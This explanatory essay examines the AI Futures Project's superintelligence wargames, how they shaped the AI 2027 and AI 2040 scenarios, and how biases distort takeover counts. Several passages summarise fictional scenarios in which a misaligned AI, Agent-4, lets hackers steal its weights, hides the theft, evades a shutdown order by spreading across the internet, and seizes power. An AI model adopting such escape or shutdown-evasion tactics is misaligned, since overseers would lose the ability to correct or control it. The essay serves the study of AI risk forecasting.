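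### Who plays, who rules and who reports

People who choose to play a game about superintelligence aren't representative of the public or of real presidents. Parzival invited anyone interested in AI who wanted to "hang out with cool nerds". It's hard to say whether this makes takeovers more or less common in the games. Someone who fears an AI takeover might shut the project down early as President, which would make takeovers rarer. The same person playing the AI might be more ruthless than average and quicker to accept that a clever plan would work.

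The facilitator's beliefs are probably a bigger problem. Kokotajlo thinks real AIs will more likely than not turn on us under current conditions, and a facilitator with this view will tend to find an AI's plans plausible. If the games in which the rogue AI was running on laptops had continued for another hour, the facilitator would have decided the ending by ruling on how well a hunted AI can recruit allies and do research on a few chips.

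The group has also changed the game over time. It has moved the start date, added Plan A games and experimented with a worried China. An overall rate would therefore depend on which versions it happened to run. Suppose AIs take over in half of standard games and a fifth of Plan A games. With 90 standard games and ten Plan A games, the overall rate is 47%. With 50 of each it's 35%. Neither number would be a forecast unless the mix of games matched the chance of a deal in the real world. (The authors of Plan A put the chance of it or something like it happening at 5–20%. Ten games in 100 falls inside that range, but there's no sign that the group chose the mix for this reason.)

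Finally, people outside the group hear about only some of the games. Suppose AIs take over in 40 of 100 games, and players write up one in ten takeovers but only one in 20 of the other games, because a takeover makes a better story. They would publish four accounts of takeovers and three of other endings, so 57% of the accounts would describe takeovers. The bias could also go the other way if players prefer to write about surprising rescues. The AIs won only once in the two games at The Curve and the two that one player compared in 2026, but we can't conclude from this that humans win three quarters of the time.

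### If the games are only meant for exploring

A natural objection is that nobody should count these outcomes, because the exercises are meant to explore what might happen. The AI Futures Project says they have helped inform its thinking about AGI, which doesn't require a rate. Smith and colleagues similarly defend RAND's games as a way to study a problem when people don't yet know which factors matter or how they are related. A single game can be enough for this purpose. Few people would have thought to plan for an international shutdown, a secret national project and an escaped AI all at once before a game produced that combination.

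This is a good reply as far as it goes, and it means the lack of a tally isn't a failing of the exercise. But it's hard to discuss 100 games without using the frequency of outcomes as evidence, and Kokotajlo himself uses it that way. When his interviewer raised the common intuition that a US-China deal is unrealistic, he replied that in the games it's "quite a common occurrence" for the two countries to agree on a radical shutdown, though usually too late. He offered this as a reason to think that options now ruled out may be reconsidered. His interviewer said the example gave her a lot of hope. That hope may be justified, but it depends on how often players agree to a shutdown, and the choice of players and the facilitator's rulings can distort that as easily as they can distort the number of takeovers.

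RAND documents its games much better. For the four runs of its cyberattack exercise, Smith and colleagues report how many current or former senior officials, government staff and analysts took part in each, 50 people in all. They also describe how they chose the players and mention small changes to the scenario between runs. Dedicated notetakers recorded every discussion. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption and its effects on society, all recorded with a standard notetaking template. RAND has also published findings from 26 games across five scenarios, one of which is shared with the first set, so some games may be in both. But these records can't show how often play ended in loss of control. In the cyberattack exercise, RAND scripted the uncontrolled AI agents,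 so no player decided the agents' goals or their responses to the officials' plans, and the exercise stopped once the officials had made their recommendations. A count of takeovers in games like this would only measure how often RAND scripted one.

### What a record of each session should contain

The AI Futures Project could collect most of what is missing on a single page per game:

- The date, the facilitator, the version of the rules and the starting state.
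- The number of players, their broad backgrounds, which roles they played, and whether they had played before.
- The possible AI goals and their odds, what the AI player drew or chose for each AI, and when. The AI player could write this down before the first turn and put it in an envelope.
- Each contested ruling that mattered, with the odds, the roll and the facilitator's reason.
- Who held decisive power at the end, whether humans could have taken it back, and whether a war had happened.
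- Whether time ran out, and what the AI player and the facilitator each think would have happened next.

It would help to start each game's record before play begins, so that a dull or embarrassing game can't be left out of the total unnoticed. Two people who weren't present could then use the notes to classify the ending independently. If they often disagreed, the categories would need revision before anyone calculated a percentage.

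None of this requires names, so even a group that plays under the Chatham House Rule could probably publish most of it. Asking for a few minutes of writing after a four-hour game seems reasonable. It may be too late to recover these details for the first 100 games unless someone kept notes. Kokotajlo says he has forgotten exactly how the game with the dictator went.

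## What the games changed in the written scenarios

The people who run the exercises also write the scenarios, so it would be surprising if the games had no effect on the scenarios, but it's much harder to say what they changed. The best evidence would be an author's statement that a game led them to change a particular passage. A game that came before a similar passage is weaker evidence, because the author may have had the idea first and built it into the game. If nobody knows which came first, the resemblance shows very little, because people who think about one problem for years tend to put the same ideas into both.

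### Which parts of AI 2027 came from play

*AI 2027* credits wargames with influencing the scenario as a whole, but up to the point where the committee has to decide about Agent-4, it doesn't trace any event in the main text to a particular game. The AI Futures Project lists wargames among five influences, alongside trend extrapolation, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasts that turned out well. A note at the Agent-4 decision is slightly more specific, saying that researching the scenario and running the exercises forced the team to be much more concrete than people usually are in these discussions. This is plausible, because someone in conversation can say that the government would step in eventually, while a facilitator has to tell the player acting as President what happens when she phones the company's chief executive.

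The way the scenario was drafted makes it hard to trace which ideas came from the games. The writers worked through one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. An idea from a game could have entered one draft and survived in the next without anyone remembering where it came from. When Kokotajlo and Lifland later tried to reconstruct the history of the forecasts, they had to rely on memory. They recalled first setting AGI in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median, which was based on arguments about training AIs to act as agents and on a crude early version of their timelines model. A game could hardly have supplied the date, since the organisers tell the players how fast AI improves.

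The theft of the model's weights probably came into the games from the scenario. The justification for it is a computer security argument in which spies use an insider's credentials to copy the model in under two hours from about 25 servers, each leaking around 4% of it. In the 2025 version of the exercise, the theft has already happened when play begins, so no player decides whether to attempt it.

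The games more plausibly influenced the scenario's cyberattacks. In the scenario, the President responds to the theft by authorising cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. The AI Futures Project reports cyberattacks in every exercise, and it had run about 25 by the time it published the scenario, so players were launching them before the authors finished that passage. But the authors could have thought of a cyberattack without a wargame. A game could have taught them more about whether such attacks work, but they don't say how the players' attacks turned out.

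It is just as unclear whether the games shaped the government's behaviour in the scenario. Labenz's safety teams blew the whistle at The Curve about four months before *AI 2027* came out with its own whistleblower. The game could have influenced the story, but leaks from AI companies were not a new idea in 2024. *AI 2027* may also draw on real events. In the scenario, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive and backs off after employees protest. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The White House passage may owe more to that episode than to the games.

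AI 2027 doesn't mention a game when it explains why the race ending was written first and a more hopeful one was added later. Players may well have influenced the details of either ending, which took several iterations. But nobody has reported that the idea for the hopeful ending came from a game in which a group slowed down.

The clearest stated link between the games and a specific part of AI 2027's plot concerns precautions that Agent-4 doesn't take against shutdown. A reader thought it should have taken them, but an author admitted that no player had tried them. The author had already considered the problem and left the story as it was. Agent-4 might, for example, be much better at AI research than at corporate politics, and the committee might act before it could react.

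He didn't claim that the story leaves the precautions out because of the games. But his comment suggests that games can influence a scenario without supplying any events. Writers who have watched 25 groups play without seeing an AI arrange its own theft will probably find that move easier to omit. The human players were less inventive than Agent-4, though, so the move's absence from the games isn't a good reason to omit it.

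### The scenario with competing AIs

The missing move appears in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the project's scenario from early 2026. Its author wrote it during MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a research training programme, with Lifland and Kokotajlo heavily involved in choosing the events. It makes two main changes to *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's American rivals are one month behind instead of three to nine, and Agent-4 prepares to be caught.

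Agent-4 helps run OpenBrain's security, and it uses that role to let Chinese hackers copy its weights and to hide the theft. In China, it allies with DeepCent's AI. After the American President orders its shutdown, it spreads its weights across the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments, and more than a dozen accept. Eventually Agent-4, its Chinese ally and an aligned American AI agree to divide space among themselves, with a quarter going to the United States and its allies. They design another AI to enforce the agreement.

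Some of these events resemble those in the games. Iranian drones hit a data centre, as missiles did in "Optimal China". A treaty switches off roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power while the hostile AI is still at large, much like the unfinished endings Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours. But the author doesn't attribute any of these to an exercise, and the resemblance alone doesn't establish a link.

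One could just as easily credit the reader who complained about Agent-4. That reader suggested, among other things, that Agent-4 could let a competitor steal its weights in a way that was hard to detect and easy to deny, and Agent-4 does almost exactly this in the new scenario. This match is closer than any with the games, but the author doesn't credit the reader either and may have thought of the idea independently.

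The author describes two early versions of the ending, one with no AI to enforce the treaty and one with an enforcer that served the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems. The finished version was surprisingly close to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and the author didn't know whether this reflected a lack of imagination or something real about the situation. Games could help answer that. If several groups started from the December 2027 position and most arrived at a similar treaty, one writer's lack of imagination would no longer explain the similarity.

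### Plan A on paper and at the table

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, a US president facing an intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029 proposes that the US and China regulate AI jointly, and China agrees. According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries take control of the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides can audit. They then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of top human experts and put huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

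The group had almost certainly played a game like this before publishing Plan A. Alexander places the release in the week after the 250th anniversary of American independence, so in early July. Kokotajlo's 80,000 Hours interview was recorded on 27 and 28 July (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), and by then the group had run about ten Plan A games. If it had started only after publication, it would have had to fit ten four-hour games into about three weeks, when it had also promised to answer the public's comments on the plan.

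The timing doesn't show whether the games shaped the plan or the plan shaped the games, because the group was already writing the plan in October 2025. For example, one Plan A game failed partly for lack of research transparency, and the published plan requires companies to publish essentially everything about how they train their models. The game may have prompted this requirement, but Kokotajlo also gives reasons for it that don't depend on any game. He says open research makes safety work easier, lets outsiders spot dangerous practices and shows the public what values a company is putting into its AIs.

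The plan seems to leave out at least one common event in the games, a US government takeover of the AI companies. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement complained that the plan considers many possibilities but never this one, although politicians would have strong reasons to do it. Players have moved toward this more than once. At The Curve they merged the American AI projects, and in another session the Trump administration had taken over the leading company. A recommended plan doesn't have to include every possibility, but if players in government roles keep trying to take control of the companies, a plan that leaves them in private hands should explain why a real president wouldn't do the same.

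### Testing a policy by writing it out

The best-documented change to Plan A came from writing. Turner and Kokotajlo (2025) describe it in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Scenario scrutiny means testing a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. If the writer can't, that counts heavily against the policy, but succeeding only means the policy has passed a first test.

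The authors wanted the US and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. Then they noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking what the other side's data centres were doing, and that much of this technology didn't exist. So they went back and added a crash programme to develop it, called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" after the American effort to produce Covid vaccines. Alexander estimates that the technology would take one to two years to develop, so work would have to start between January 2027 and January 2028 for a deal in January 2029. Turner and Kokotajlo report that this also changed their current policy priorities, a stronger claim than they have made about the effect of any particular game.

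The method can expose other weaknesses too. For instance, many people want America to beat China to AGI but don't know what America should do during its year in the lead. Turner and Kokotajlo also apply the method to laws that make AI companies liable for harm. They put such a law into *AI 2027* at the point where OpenBrain suspects Agent-4 and DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain still has to choose between risking a takeover and giving up its lead, and the law doesn't make that choice much easier. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI could reply that this is the wrong story for testing liability. Turner and Kokotajlo accept this, and think arguing over which story is more likely would be useful.

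They recommend asking at each step what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever serves it best, given its constraints and what the others are doing. If a scenario has China honouring a treaty it would gain by breaking, the writer has to explain why.

Playing out a scenario makes it easier to find ways to cheat on a treaty because a different person looks after each actor's interests. A writer who has spent months on the treaty hopes there are no good ways to cheat, while the person playing China has no such stake in it. The AI Futures Project says its exercise is useful partly because players follow the incentives of their roles, which it argues keeps the resulting stories roughly in equilibrium.

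The games are only loosely in equilibrium, though, because a player has half an hour per turn and no staff. Kokotajlo thought China could have been bolder in "Optimal China". If he's right, that game wasn't in equilibrium, because China's player didn't take a better option. One game shows how one person responded to a situation, and finding the best response may take many games.

Real leaders may not follow their incentives. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed to Donald Trump's tariffs and argued that testing a plan against actors' incentives makes little sense when governments act on ego or whim. One of the authors replied that he didn't believe the world was in equilibrium and used the idea only as a sanity check. He counted it against a plan if a major actor had to act against its incentives, but a good argument that the actor would do so could answer the objection.

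Plan A needs an argument of that kind. According to Alexander, America acts wisely in the scenario because the authors decided it would, while its rivals still have to behave believably. The organisers did much the same in the game resembling Plan A, so the scenario and the game could only explore what might happen after a president proposed the deal.

Writers have a large advantage over players because they can go back and change earlier events. When Turner and Kokotajlo discovered that their treaty had no inspection technology, they put a programme for it earlier in the story. A player acting as President who discovers the same thing in the fourth turn has to manage without the technology. Games are therefore better for showing how much damage a gap in a plan would do, while rewriting is better for fixing it. Alternating the two would make sense, and the group may well do so, but it hasn't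 published an example of a plan before and after a game.

### Can a game confirm the forecast it starts from?

A game that starts from a forecast's scenario can't independently confirm that forecast. If the organisers supply both the superhuman coder and the pace of progress, a game that reaches superintelligence within a year mostly reflects those assumptions.

*AI 2027* drew on the early games, and later groups have played from the finished scenario. Someone who treats the scenario and a later game as two separate reasons to expect a race is therefore partly counting the evidence from the early games twice.

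Turner and Kokotajlo recognise a related danger. People tend to judge an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it, so writing a scenario in great detail can make its authors overestimate its chances. They don't extend the point to the exercise, but hosts commonly ask players to read the scenario beforehand, so a race with China may be the future those players find easiest to imagine when the game starts.

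The best defence of the games is that they test the human choices made after the starting state. The forecast can specify that Agent-4 exists, but the person playing the President still has to decide whether to keep using it. If groups of very different people keep making the same decision, we learn something about the pressures in that situation, whether or not it ever arises. One example is the observation that players, making their own choices, trust AIs more and more in order to beat other humans.

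Such choices can be weaker evidence of what real leaders would do if the players have read the scenario. In an invented example, an observer thinks real leaders are equally likely to race or to slow down. Players who haven't read the scenario race 90% of the time if real leaders would race, and 30% of the time if real leaders would slow down. Seeing these players race should raise the observer's estimate of the chance that real leaders would race from 50% to 75%. Players who have read the scenario race 90% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, because they expect the story to involve racing. Seeing them race should raise the estimate from 50% to only about 53%.

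Recruiting players who haven't read *AI 2027* would help, and so would changing the starting state. The AI Futures Project could begin some games from the scenario with competing AIs, where the leading company is only a month ahead of its American rivals. If players raced just as readily from there, the result wouldn't depend on OpenBrain's large lead. But they would still be playing in a world the group designed, so a forecast by people who disagree with the group would be a better test.

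### Two endings and about a hundred games

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a criticism that the games might have been able to answer. MIRI is an American nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, but the piece gives its author's opinion, not the institute's. The author admires *AI 2027* and largely shares its fears, but finds it "unrealistically smooth", arguing that writers who always choose the most plausible next step leave out wars, terrorist attacks, scandals and sudden regulation. Each is unlikely in any given month, but a few years without any such surprise would be very strange. Surprises also tend to slow events down more than they speed them up, so a scenario that omits them moves too fast.

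A small calculation shows why this is hard to fix. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with one continuation that has a 60% chance and four alternatives that have 10% each. A story that always takes the most likely continuation has a 0.6% chance of coming true. One that includes a single specified surprise has a 0.1% chance, making it six times less likely. Yet a typical run of events would contain about four surprises, so a scenario can't be both the most likely single story and a typical one.

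Each game can take a different path. Some of the project's games have included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have ended in a world war. In *AI 2027*, before the story splits, such events are mostly options that people discuss. Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, the Pentagon draws up plans to strike Chinese data centres, and diplomats consider an arms control treaty. These passages may be traces of games in which players did such things, but anyone who had followed the debate about AI and China could have written the same list.

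The variety in the games also falls short of what MIRI's author wants, because it comes mostly from players' decisions and from dice rolls on contested moves. A terrorist attack or a criminal chief executive enters the game only if a player thinks of it. AI improves on schedule unless the players interfere, so delays don't accumulate by themselves. The games might therefore have made *AI 2027* more turbulent but not much slower.

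Turner and Kokotajlo concede that a scenario has to choose one path, because it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI with 38% probability. In a game, a facilitator can give that event a 38% chance and roll dice, so the next group may get the other result. The project addresses this limit in its written work by publishing more scenarios with different starting conditions and branches. It has also offered $2,500 for high-quality alternatives by other people. MIRI's author objected to the single clear leader in *AI 2027*, which the scenario with competing AIs removes.

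The group could preserve more of the games' variety with shorter branches. *AI 2040* already contains a few, including Plan S, which aims for a much longer delay. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, Kokotajlo said he gave these branches less detail than the main story and left their endings ambiguous. A page or two would be enough to describe a game in which the President seized the companies or Taiwan fell in the second turn. If the group also noted which session each branch came from, readers wouldn't have to infer the games' influence from similarities.
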